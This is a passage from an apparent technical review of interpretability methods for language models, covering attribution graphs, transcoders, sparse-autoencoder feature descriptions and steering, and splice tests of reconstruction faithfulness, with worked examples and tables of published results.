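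Another limitation is that the graph treats attention patterns as constant. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally". It doesn't explain why the model attended to that token, which is the interesting part. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

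Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) question whether transcoder features correspond to the model's own computation. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, they examined 13 open transcoders and found that many features were near copies of single neurons. These "neuron features" were a minority of each dictionary but often made up around half of all feature activations in late layers. The other features varied more between training runs with different random seeds.

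Shabalin and Piotrowski also compared the slopes of a transcoder for Gemma 3 4B with those of the feed-forward network it imitates, on a scale where 1 means perfect alignment. The whole transcoder scored about 0.3, as did its neuron features alone, while all its other features together scored about 0.05. This suggests that many edges in an attribution graph describe the transcoder and not the model. In a preliminary analysis of two cross-layer transcoders, the features that relied most on writing to later layers were the least similar to neurons, which casts doubt on the shortcuts that make those graphs easy to read.

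They then replaced the feed-forward networks with only their most active neurons, plus a trained linear map to correct the output. Measured by KL divergence, the resulting output distributions were closer to the original model's than those from transcoders, although the activations were less accurate. This strengthens the case that Arora and colleagues made for building circuits from neurons. However, transcoders were much better at representing specific two-word phrases, and they represented the concept "red" separately, whereas the model used three neurons with mixed meanings. The slope test also covers only very small changes. It doesn't undermine the Sacramento result, which the researchers got by changing the original model's activations and observing its answer.

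### One token or the whole distribution

A feature's importance also depends on which aspect of the output one wants to explain. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", which it gives a 65% probability. One path runs through "say a sport" features and raises the logits of basketball, football and other sports. The other starts from Michael Jordan and raises "basketball" while lowering "football". Both paths help explain the logit of "basketball", but the first matters much less for the difference between "basketball" and "football" because it raises both.

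The three-token example with logits of 2, 1 and 0 makes it possible to compare four such measures. In each row, a different feature changes the logits:

| Added to the logits of A, B, C | Change in A's logit | Change in A's logit minus B's | Change in A's probability | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | +1 | 0 | +0.040 | 0.031 |
| 1, 0, 0 | +1 | +1 | +0.179 | 0.097 |
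| 0, −1, 1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0.155 |

The first three features look equally important when measured by A's logit, although the first has no effect on the probabilities. The last feature changes the distribution most, by swapping the probabilities of B and C, but this change wouldn't appear in a graph drawn only for A's logit or in A's probability.

Probabilities also make gradient estimates less reliable. The earlier feature, with a strength of 6, raises B's logit from 1 to 7. Ablating it lowers B's probability by 0.75, but the gradient estimate is only 0.045 because the softmax is almost flat near a probability of 1. For the logit difference, the gradient gives the exact answer, 6. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference to accuracy for a similar reason. The logit difference can detect a component that contributes consistently without ever changing the top answer.

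*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source tool for making attribution graphs. By default, it includes the most likely tokens until they cover 95% of the probability, up to ten tokens. Users can also choose particular tokens or a direction such as the difference between two logits. When a prompt has hundreds of plausible continuations, ten tokens may cover only a small part of the distribution. Pruning also weights each token's logit by its probability, so it tends to remove features that matter only for unlikely tokens.

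Explaining the whole distribution requires a different calculation, because the obvious approach always gives zero. The KL divergence between the original and changed distributions is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its slope there is zero for every feature. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use the curvature instead. If the normalised final vector changes by a small amount δ, then

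KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ, where F = W_Uᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) W_U

This is the approximation Kadav and colleagues used, written in terms of the final vector. F is the Fisher information matrix, and its leading eigenvector u₁ is the direction in which a small change to the final vector alters the distribution most.

Liu and colleagues measure the influence of input tokens rather than features. If Jₜ is the matrix of slopes from the embedding of input token t to the final vector, the token's influence is the length of vᵀJₜ, where v depends on what is being explained. For influence on an output token's logit, v is that token's row of the unembedding. For influence on the distribution as a whole, v is u₁, and for influence on the model's confidence, it is the direction of the final vector. The same projection works for a feature if one multiplies vᵀ by the matrix of slopes from the feature's layer to the final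 vector, and then by the feature's decoder direction.

The tests covered six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using passages with a missing last word and translations from German. Each test removed the input tokens with the highest influence and measured the drop in the log-probability of the correct next token. The distribution and confidence measures beat older gradient methods in 10 of 12 comparisons, even though neither used the correct token. The margins were often small. In Llama-3.2 1B, the average drop on the missing-word task was 1.32 for the distribution measure, 1.28 for the best older method and 0.26 for random tokens.

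The distribution measure is most useful when there are several good continuations. When Llama-3.2 3B translated a difficult line of Dante, it spread its probability over words that would each have begun a different phrasing. Explaining one word's logit would have covered only one of those phrasings. The distribution measure linked the whole set to the relevant Italian phrase. But the measure is a length and has no sign, so it doesn't show which of the English words each Italian word made more likely.

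## Does what activates a feature tell you what it does to the output?

Researchers usually name a feature after the text that activates it. They run the model on a large collection of text, keep the passages on which the feature is most active, and have a language model summarise what those passages have in common. They score the summary by how well it predicts the feature's activations on new text. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks scored about as well on this test as those of trained ones.

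The SAE's encoder determines when a feature is active, while the feature's effect on the output depends on its decoder direction and on the later layers. A description of the inputs that activate a feature may therefore not describe its effect on the output. For example, a feature that is active on opening brackets may raise the logits of closing brackets. The description "active on opening brackets" would be accurate and predict new activations well, but anyone who expected the feature to produce opening brackets would be wrong.

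A feature's description is based on a correlation, so it may be wrong even about what in the input activates the feature. Passages that share one property usually share others, and the description may be based on the wrong one.

### Supposed reasoning features

Several groups have looked for features that represent reasoning by comparing activations on worked solutions with activations on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, repeated this search in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They kept the 100 features whose activations differed most in each combination, then tested whether those features responded to reasoning or to something that accompanies it.

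For the first test, Ma and colleagues inserted a few of the tokens on which a feature was most active into ordinary web text. In every combination, between 45% and 90% of the candidate features became more active. That range includes shifts as small as 0.2 standard deviations, and they classified each feature by the insertion method that had the strongest effect. In their main results, 23–66% of candidates shifted by at least 0.8 standard deviations.

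The features that did not react went through a second test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed what pattern a feature detected, wrote text that had the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased reasoning passages to remove the pattern. Many features responded to openers such as "Let's break down". None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a reasoning feature. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples, so a feature that tracked reasoning in most texts could still have failed.

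Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose reasoning text always contains a cue such as "wait", which the model represents along one direction with strength 3. The rest of the reasoning signal also has length 3 but is spread evenly over 100 directions, so its strength along each is 0.3. With λ = 1, an L1 penalty subtracts 0.5 from each strength and sets any strength below 0.5 to zero. The cue is left with a strength of 2.5 and the rest of the signal is lost, even if the SAE has a feature for each of the 100 directions. So the information may well be in the activation, but spread too thinly for any single feature to represent it.

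Steering the top three candidates in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model did not improve its reasoning. Ma and colleagues describe the changes as minimal, but five of the six accuracy scores fell. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, steering one feature reduced accuracy from 37.9% to 13.6%. Higher scores wouldn't have shown what the features represent either. Ma and colleagues point out that steering a feature for "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often and change how it continues, whether or not the feature represents second thoughts.

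### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two sides of a feature separately. Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens with the feature's highest logit weights. For the input score, they took up to 100 passages that strongly activate the feature and noted the token on which it peaked in each:

input score = share of these peak tokens that are among the 20

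For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the feature far above its normal strength. They then found whichever of the 20 tokens ranked highest in the output distribution. If r is its rank, p its probability and |V| the size of the vocabulary,

P = (1 − r / |V|) · p

output score = P(with the feature raised) − P(without)

The rank has little effect on the output score in practice. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so even for the hundredth-ranked token the factor in brackets is 0.9996. The 20 tokens also start with very little probability after a neutral prompt, so the output score is roughly the probability that steering gives to the most likely of them.

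A layer-8 feature in Gemma 2 that is active on the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering had no useful effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A layer-22 feature whose top tokens are forms of "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. The right amount of steering produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, and too much made the model repeat "hair".

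Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third it was the other way round, and features in between usually scored low on both. This agrees with Liu and Deng's counts, in which the share of features with coherent tokens rose towards the output.

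Few features scored high on both, and steering with those that did often had unexpected effects. One feature's top token was "contact", but steering with it repeatedly produced "lenses". Steering with a feature for "long" produced "term". In both cases the model wrote a word that often follows the feature's top token, as it had when it wrote "school" after "primary". These features still got high output scores because "lenses" and "term" were also among their 20 tokens.

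The scores don't separate features as cleanly as the names "input feature" and "output feature" suggest. The "hair" feature must be active on something in the input, though not on the word "hair". Some of the high input scores in early layers may arise because Gemma 2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so early features in Llama 3.1 might score much lower. The output score misses features that make tokens less likely or make thousands of tokens slightly more likely.

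### Choosing features for steering

If activating text is a poor guide to a feature's effect, then steering with features chosen by their descriptions should work poorly. AxBench, a benchmark from 2025, seemed to show that SAE features steer badly. A language model gives each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the intended concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so an answer that only repeats "hair" fifty times scores zero however well it covers the concept.

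Arad and colleagues reran the SAE part of AxBench on Gemma 2 9B, leaving out features with low output scores. The table compares their results with figures from the original benchmark. LoRA trains a small set of extra weights, and LoReFT and ReFT-r1 train edits to the activations.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (AxBench) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (AxBench) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
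| ReFT-r1 (AxBench) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (AxBench) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE features (AxBench) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's SAE scores. Filtering multiplied their own unfiltered scores by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, three quarters of the increase over AxBench was present before filtering. They suggest that different instructions or an unstable judge may explain why their unfiltered scores differ from AxBench's.

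The filtered features also cover fewer concepts than the other methods in the table. The 0.546 score doesn't apply to concepts whose features failed the filter, while prompting can be used for every concept and scores about twice as high. The result does show that much of the reason for the SAEs' low scores was that some features had little effect on the tokens they were supposed to promote.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) later confirmed that the output score helps in choosing features for steering. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, they trained 90 SAEs of five types on three models and scored them with AxBench's method. Selecting features by output score raised the average steering score by 71–80%, depending on the model.

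### Are interpretable SAEs more useful?

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with better descriptions also steer better. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how well a language model's descriptions predicted activations on new text. Across all pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance (Kendall's rank correlation of 0.298). The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features per token. Among those with 520 or more, it was slightly negative, though not clearly different from zero.

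They then tried a way of selecting features that ignores descriptions and top tokens altogether. It measures how much a feature changes the model's confidence in its likeliest next tokens. For the k most likely tokens,

Cₖ = −(1/k) Σ log pⱼ

Wang and colleagues computed Cₖ with and without the feature amplified, and favoured features that changed it most in either direction. They describe a lower Cₖ as higher confidence, which is true for k = 1 but can be false for larger k. In the three-token example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, C₃ is 1.41. Halving the temperature sharpens the distribution but raises C₃ to 2.14, because the two less likely tokens become much less likely. This doesn't affect which features they selected, because they used only the size of the change.

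| Average steering score | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selection by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selection by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score, but the averages in the table rise by only 41%, 37% and 13%. Both can be true if the 52.52% is an average of percentages and SAEs with low scores improved most. The procedure also tried several groups of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, so the reported gains may be larger than a user would get with a fixed rule.

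Wang and colleagues report that the correlation between interpretability and usefulness vanishes after selection. They base this on a correlation of −0.07 (95% interval −0.20 to 0.07) between interpretability and the percentage gain from selection, whereas the earlier 0.298 was the correlation between interpretability and the steering score itself. The new result shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selection, but leaves open whether it still predicts how well the selected features steer. If all SAEs gained about the same percentage, the more interpretable ones would keep whatever lead they had before.

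### Steering beyond the normal range

All of these steering tests push a feature to strengths it may never reach on real text, so their results may describe a state the model is never in. The output score is an extreme case because it adds the feature at ten times the strength of the most active feature at that position. Suppose a hundred features were all as active as the strongest one, with decoder directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. Their sum would be √100, or ten, times as long as one of them, which is the length of the added vector. In practice, most active features are much weaker than the strongest. Arad and colleagues also run the model on the SAE's reconstruction, which removes the reconstruction error. Because each layer normalises its input, later layers receive an activation dominated by a single feature.

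A feature that normally does very little can have a strong effect in that state, because a token's odds change exponentially with the feature's strength. With the normalisation held fixed, a feature that multiplies the odds by 1.65 at a strength of 0.5 multiplies them by about 22,000 at a strength of 10.

The output score can also understate a feature's importance. The prompt "In my experience," provides almost no context. If a feature directs attention to an earlier name, its output score will be low here because the prompt contains no name, however much the feature matters on other prompts.

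For choosing steering features, the objection has limited force. Steering is artificial anyway, and the score predicted how well features worked at smaller amounts of steering that kept the text coherent. Features that scored above 0.9 produced their own top tokens 1.1 to 1.4 times per 20-token continuation, compared with about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features. Removing random features made no difference. (This test is partly circular, since it counts the same 20 tokens as the output score. The AxBench judge doesn't count them.)

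A high output score is weak evidence that a feature explains the model's ordinary probabilities, because it shows what the feature can do when someone amplifies it. Liu and Deng ablated features on text where they were naturally active, which shows how much the features contribute there.

### Two features for "green"

A feature's effect can also depend on the question. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), preliminary work from Anthropic, describes two transcoder features that looked almost the same. Both were active on the word "green" in a question about the colour of grass, and both had top activating texts about green in computer code and top tokens related to green. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but inhibiting the other had no effect.

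The two features differed in which later features they influenced. The one that changed the answer was connected to features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other was connected to features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes, the six-digit codes used in web pages. When Goel and colleagues asked the model for the hex value of green, inhibiting this second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. The second feature therefore had a strong effect on the output, but only when the model was about to write a colour code, so a score based on a single neutral prompt could easily have missed it.

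To see whether such connections help in general, Goel and colleagues collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. They scored the rankings on a scale where 0 means the right feature always came first and random guessing would average 0.5.

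| Information about each feature | Average rank of the right feature |
|---|---|
| Activating texts | 0.457 |
| Activating texts and top tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating texts and connected later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Opus did little better than chance when given activating texts and top tokens, the two things that most feature browsers display. The groups were chosen because their features looked alike, so the usual descriptions will do better on randomly chosen ones. Ten groups is also a small sample, and Opus was often wrong even with all three kinds of information. Inhibiting a feature in these tests means multiplying its strength by a negative number, which also takes it outside its normal range.

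According to Arad and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues had already proposed in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) describing SAE features by both their activations and their effect on the output, estimated by projecting the features onto the vocabulary. The "green" features show a limit of that projection, because it gave related tokens for both.

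### Judging neurons by what they add

The distinction between input and output also matters in the dispute over whether neurons are interpretable. Researchers usually call a neuron polysemantic because of the texts that activate it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead looked at what each neuron contributes to the output, using the Jacobian lens to interpret the vector it adds.

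One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the output "John" both for a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs alone suggest that it mixes two unrelated subjects, and an automated description of when it is active does not mention the name.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. By this standard, a neuron that responds to many kinds of text need not be ambiguous. This standard is easier to meet than the old one, though, because a neuron always adds the same vector, apart from its size and sign, so what it adds can vary far less than what activates it. Researchers also can't predict when a neuron will add "John" just from knowing that it does.

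Tigges and colleagues likewise treat a neuron's role in the model's computation as more important than the similarity of its activating texts. They also tested whether a description of when a neuron fires is enough to reproduce its effect. A language model used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. For strong activations, these predictions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from ablating the neuron. They found that neurons have most of their influence when their activation is in the top or bottom 3% of its range, which supports starting from the texts with the strongest activations.

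Using both kinds of information seems to work for steering as well. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what makes them fire and what they contribute to the output, and found that steering open models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods. The approach worked less well for detecting harmful text, where the neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

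## How much of the distribution survives when features replace the activation?

Even accurate descriptions of every active feature would leave out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. To measure how much the output distribution depends on that missing part, researchers use a splice test. They run the model up to the SAE's layer, replace the activation h with the reconstruction ĥ, usually at every token position, and run the remaining layers normally. Then they compare the new next-token distribution, q, with the original, p. Unlike ablation, the splice test deliberately removes the reconstruction error.

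### Scoring the splice

The most direct score is KL(p‖q), averaged over many positions. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026), which applies SAEs to a transformer that models the course of diseases, uses this direction, with the original model as the reference.

A second score is the added cross-entropy, the rise in the model's ordinary loss on real text:

added cross-entropy = loss of the spliced model − loss of the original model

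The two scores are closely related. If the reconstruction lowers A's logit by 1 in the three-token example with logits of 2, 1 and 0, the loss rises by 0.45 nats when the next token is A and falls by 0.55 nats when it is B or C. The average of these changes, weighted by the original model's probabilities, is 0.12 nats, which is KL(p‖q).

But real text doesn't have to follow the model's probabilities. If A came next in only about 55% of such places, rather than the 66.5% the model predicts, the increases and decreases in loss would nearly cancel, and the added cross-entropy would be close to zero even though the distribution had shifted every time. If A were rarer still, the spliced model would have a lower loss than the original. The loss can also stay the same at a single position when the distribution changes. Swapping the probabilities of B and C gives a KL divergence of 0.155 nats but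 leaves the loss unchanged whenever A comes next.

A small change in average loss is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. In *Breaking the Block*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on chat models, feeding in each conversation separately instead of joining unrelated texts into long blocks. They report changes in loss from −0.51% to 0.37%. That is a very good average result, but it doesn't show how far individual distributions moved.

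The third score, loss recovered, puts the added cross-entropy on a scale:

loss recovered = 1 − (spliced loss − original loss) / (baseline loss − original loss)

The baseline is a run in which the activation carries no information about the text. Some researchers replace the activation with zeros and others with its average value. Suppose the original loss is 2.5 nats and the spliced loss is 2.8. If zeros raise the loss to 12.5, the SAE has recovered 97% of the increase, but if the average activation raises it to 5.5, the figure is 90%. Zeros tend to give the higher figure because a model never receives an all-zero activation in normal use and its predictions can fail completely when it does.

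Comparing an SAE with a zero baseline can make its error look small. The figures in *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) imply that replacing the activation with zeros raised the loss of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by roughly 7 nats. An ordinary TopK SAE that added 0.10 nats therefore recovered more than 98% of the loss, even though it lowered the probability of the right token by about a tenth (as a geometric mean).

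Gao and colleagues (2024) measured the damage in training compute instead. When they inserted a TopK SAE's reconstructions into GPT-4, the loss rose to that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, according to *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025). Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a small percentage increase in loss can be equivalent to losing most of the training compute. Much of the later work on SAE designs has aimed to lower this loss without using more active features.

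The drop in exam scores looks smaller. When Chen and colleagues inserted an SAE into Gemma 2 2B, its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, fell from 49.3% to 44.2%. Accuracy for Gemma 2 27B fell from 72.1% to 70.9%. A model's answer changes only when a different option becomes the most probable, so accuracy can stay the same even when the probabilities change.

### Equal errors with unequal effects

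The standard SAE loss ignores the direction of an error. To see how much the direction can matter, suppose the final vector has four coordinates. The first three are the logits of A, B and C, and no token's row in the unembedding uses the fourth. With the normalisation held fixed, all the errors below have a squared length of 1:

| Error in the reconstruction | Logits of A, B, C | KL divergence (nats) |
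|---|---|---|
| fourth coordinate raised by 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0 |
| first three coordinates each raised by 0.58 | 2.58, 1.58, 0.58 | 0 |
| third coordinate lowered by 1 | 2, 1, −1 | 0.03 |
| first coordinate lowered by 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 0.12 |

In GPT-2 Small's residual stream, SAE errors change the output distribution about two to four and a half times as much as random errors of the same size, measured by KL divergence. Gurnee found this in 2024 by replacing activations with random vectors that were exactly as far from the original as the SAE's reconstruction was. Random errors might not matter much because the residual stream has 768 dimensions. A random error of length 1 typically has a component of only about 0.04 along any particular direction, so it would rarely do much to the few directions that decide a prediction.

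Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, took up this result, described such errors as pathological, and looked for structure in them. "Dark matter" is their name for the part of the activation that SAEs fail to explain. They found that a fixed linear map of the original activation predicts about half of the error vector, and more than 90% of the variation in its length from token to token. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same passages poorly. The predictable half of the error could consist of features the SAE has not learned yet. They suggest that the rest may be of a different kind, including errors the SAE introduces. If so, a larger dictionary would remove only some of the damage.

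Later experiments support the idea that part of the error is simple. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) retrained SAEs to reduce their effect on the output. A rank-2 correction to the SAE's weights, which can change a weight matrix's output along only two directions, captured more than half of the benefit. Other small corrections, placed after the SAE, achieved about 60% of the benefit but hardly helped when added to an SAE that was already retrained. Karvonen concludes that all these methods fix the same easily corrected error. But even the full retraining left at least half of the added loss, so this error explains only part of what Gurnee saw.

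### Training on the output distribution

The obvious remedy is to include the output distribution in the training, which Braun and colleagues proposed in 2024 under the name end-to-end SAEs. Each training step runs the original model and the spliced model on the same text, computes the KL divergence between their outputs, and adjusts the SAE to reduce it. Chen and colleagues describe a version in which the divergence replaces the squared error completely, and Karvonen describes one that uses both.

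Training an SAE on KL divergence alone allows its reconstruction to differ from the original activation, because many different activations can lead to the same output. In Karvonen's comparison, the model's loss was almost identical with SAEs trained with or without the squared error, but those trained without it reconstructed the activations much less accurately.

End-to-end training is also expensive. It needs two passes through the language model and a backward pass at every step, about four times the computation of ordinary SAE training by Karvonen's estimate. It also prevents researchers from saving activations once and shuffling them. Karvonen therefore trained SAEs on squared error as usual and added the KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens, with the loss

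½ (squared error + α · KL), where α = squared error / KL

Recomputing α for every batch keeps the two parts equal in size. Without this adjustment, their sizes differed by a factor of 50 to 1,000, depending on the model and layer.

The short fine-tune closed 20–50% of the gap between the spliced model's loss and the original model's. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training for SAEs with 40, 80 or 160 active features and took about half the time. With only 20 active features, it did worse, and training had not yet levelled off.

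Results were mixed on SAEBench, a standard collection of tests for SAEs. After the fine-tune, ReLU SAEs did better on sparse probing, which checks whether a few features can detect a known concept, and on RAVEL, which checks whether changing a single fact about something leaves related facts intact. They did worse on spurious correlation removal, in which researchers train a biased classifier and try to remove the bias by ablating features. The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. SAEs trained end to end from the start scored notably lower on several tests, although their spliced loss was similar.

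Some of these declines now matter less. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined six SAEBench tests and advises against using two, spurious correlation removal and the related targeted probe perturbation test. At some settings, scores on both fell as an SAE was trained for longer, which would make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. The lower RAVEL scores of end-to-end SAEs are harder to dismiss, since Chanin found one of RAVEL's two measures fairly reliable.

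Chen and colleagues adapted the language model to the SAE. They inserted a trained SAE, froze it along with the model's original weights, and trained small additional weight matrices to bring the spliced model's output closer to the original's. In Gemma 2 models, 15 million tokens of training closed 30–55% of the loss gap, leaving an added loss of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. Changing only the layer directly after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from changing all later layers, which again suggests that the error is fairly simple.

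Adaptation helped more when several SAEs were present, because their errors compound. With SAEs at seven layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the total loss was 7.83 nats before adaptation and 2.78 after.

Although the average loss fell, loss rose on 37% of tokens. The distribution didn't necessarily become less faithful at all of those positions, since the spliced model may previously have given the correct token a higher probability by accident. But an SAE with a better average isn't necessarily better for explaining a single prediction.

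### Do output-trained features describe the same computation?

An SAE's reconstruction can preserve the model's output distribution while misrepresenting the steps that led to it. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the reconstruction might drop "Texas" from the activation but add a direction that raises the logit of "Austin", leaving the next-token distribution unchanged. The error would show only if the model used the state again later, or if a researcher tried to change the state. The tuned lens has the same weakness, since it can produce an answer before the model has computed it.

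Comparing activations after the splice is one way to check whether the spliced model computes its output differently from the original. If it does, its activations at later layers should move away from the original ones. Chen and colleagues found that they moved slightly closer after adaptation. This suggests that the computation stays similar, but adaptation changes the model's weights, so the result can't establish what the features mean in the original model.

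The SAEs of Zeng and colleagues show that an SAE can describe a model less accurately because it improves the model's predictions. For each token, they used gradients to find the layer whose activation mattered most for predicting the next token, then trained a single SAE on the selected activations. With 64 active features, splicing in the reconstructions lowered the loss by 0.20 nats, for a loss recovered of 1.03. The gain persisted when they chose the layer using the model's own top prediction, so it didn't come only from the choice of layer leaking the right answer.

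However, the output distribution was further from the original than with an ordinary TopK SAE, with a KL divergence of 495 compared with 109. These values are too large to be nats per token, so only the comparison is meaningful. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder to match the original distribution, the divergence fell to 98, but the loss rose to 0.07 nats above the original model's and the loss recovered fell to 0.99.

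Zeng and colleagues argue that their SAE removes parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the prediction, and that the higher divergence reflects sharper predictions rather than real damage. Their SAE may be useful for finding features that help prediction. But the original model makes all its predictions, including the mistaken ones, with those parts present, so the fine-tuned version is better for explaining the model's probabilities, despite its higher loss.

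*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) moves further from reconstructing activations. An encoder turns each activation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into 16 active concepts out of 32,768. A second language model receives the concepts from 16 consecutive tokens and predicts the next 16 tokens of the text. Training on the text itself worked slightly better than training to match the original model's distribution. The concepts therefore capture information in an activation about the coming text, some of which the original model may not use for its own next-token prediction.

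Huang and colleagues also compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs trained on KL divergence. The interpretability of the KL-trained features levelled off at around 72 million training tokens, and the features covered fewer of the user attributes in a test set. Increasing the number of active features from 16 to 50 helped ordinary SAEs much more than KL-trained ones. They suggest that the KL objective may be too easy. If a few features are enough to reproduce the output, training does little to make the SAE represent the rest of the activation. That would explain why KL-trained SAEs can do well on the splice test and still be worse at showing what the model represents.

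### A certificate for the spliced model

All these scores are averages over a sample of text. In June 2026, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, proposed a certificate that extends the splice test to unseen text from the same source. It gives an upper limit on the original model's average loss, derived by way of the SAE:

original loss ≤ spliced loss + loss gap + Δ · η

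To calculate it, they first run the SAE on 2.24 million tokens and collect every feature that is ever among the 64 strongest into a feature pool. The spliced loss is the model's loss when the SAE may use only features in the pool. The loss gap is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the unrestricted SAE. The third term covers new texts that need a feature outside the pool, where η is the probability of such a text and Δ is the largest possible difference in loss.

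Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal first mix the model's probabilities in equal parts with a uniform distribution. Their certificate gives an upper bound on the resulting loss that holds with 95% confidence. The bound includes corrections for the finite number of test texts, and these corrections shrink as that number grows. They call a certificate non-vacuous if its bound is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

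The main results also use a stricter version, with a penalty for the number of different pools that could have been chosen. The table gives the values, in bits, at the first sample size where the stricter limit beat uniform guessing:

| Model and layer | Test texts | Original loss | Spliced loss | Basic limit | Stricter limit | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 9.18 | 13.96 | 15.62 |
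| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5,008 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

The models can't be ranked from this table, since the SAEs and the layers differ as well. Gemma-2B was tested at one layer only. In GPT-2 Small, the basic limit was about the same at all six layers tested. In Llama-3-8B, depth made an enormous difference:

| Llama-3-8B layer | Loss gap (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Same top token as original | Lowest possible limit (bits) |
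|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 12.05 | 1% | 26.29 |
| 12 | 6.84 | 7.70 | 15% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 5.45 | 5.93 | 18% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 3.45 | 3.87 | 36% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 2.61 | 2.96 | 47% | 10.72 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 1.11 | 67% | 7.17 |

The last column leaves out the corrections for sample size. At layer 16 and below, the limit exceeds the 16.97 bits of a uniform guess, so no amount of test data could produce a useful certificate. Layer 16 exceeds that figure only slightly, and only because about 5% of texts needed a feature outside the pool. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal traced the error through the network and found that later layers do better because the SAEs there matched the model more closely to begin with and the remaining layers amplified the mismatch less.

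These results probably make the Llama SAEs look worse than they are. Their designers built them to use 192 active features, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal allowed only 64 so that all three models had the same number. With 128 active features, the layer-30 SAE needed about 1,000 test texts instead of 5,000. The texts were also only 32 tokens long.

However, a certificate can be non-vacuous even when the spliced model's predictions differ greatly from the original's. When the spliced model is nearly always the worse predictor, its loss is about equal to the original loss plus the gap, and the formula adds the gap a second time. For Llama-3-8B, with an original loss of 5.3 bits, the limit stays below the loss of a uniform guess as long as the gap is under about 5.8 bits. Layer 20 meets this condition, given 450,000 test texts, although the spliced model's top token there differs from the original's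 almost two times out of three.

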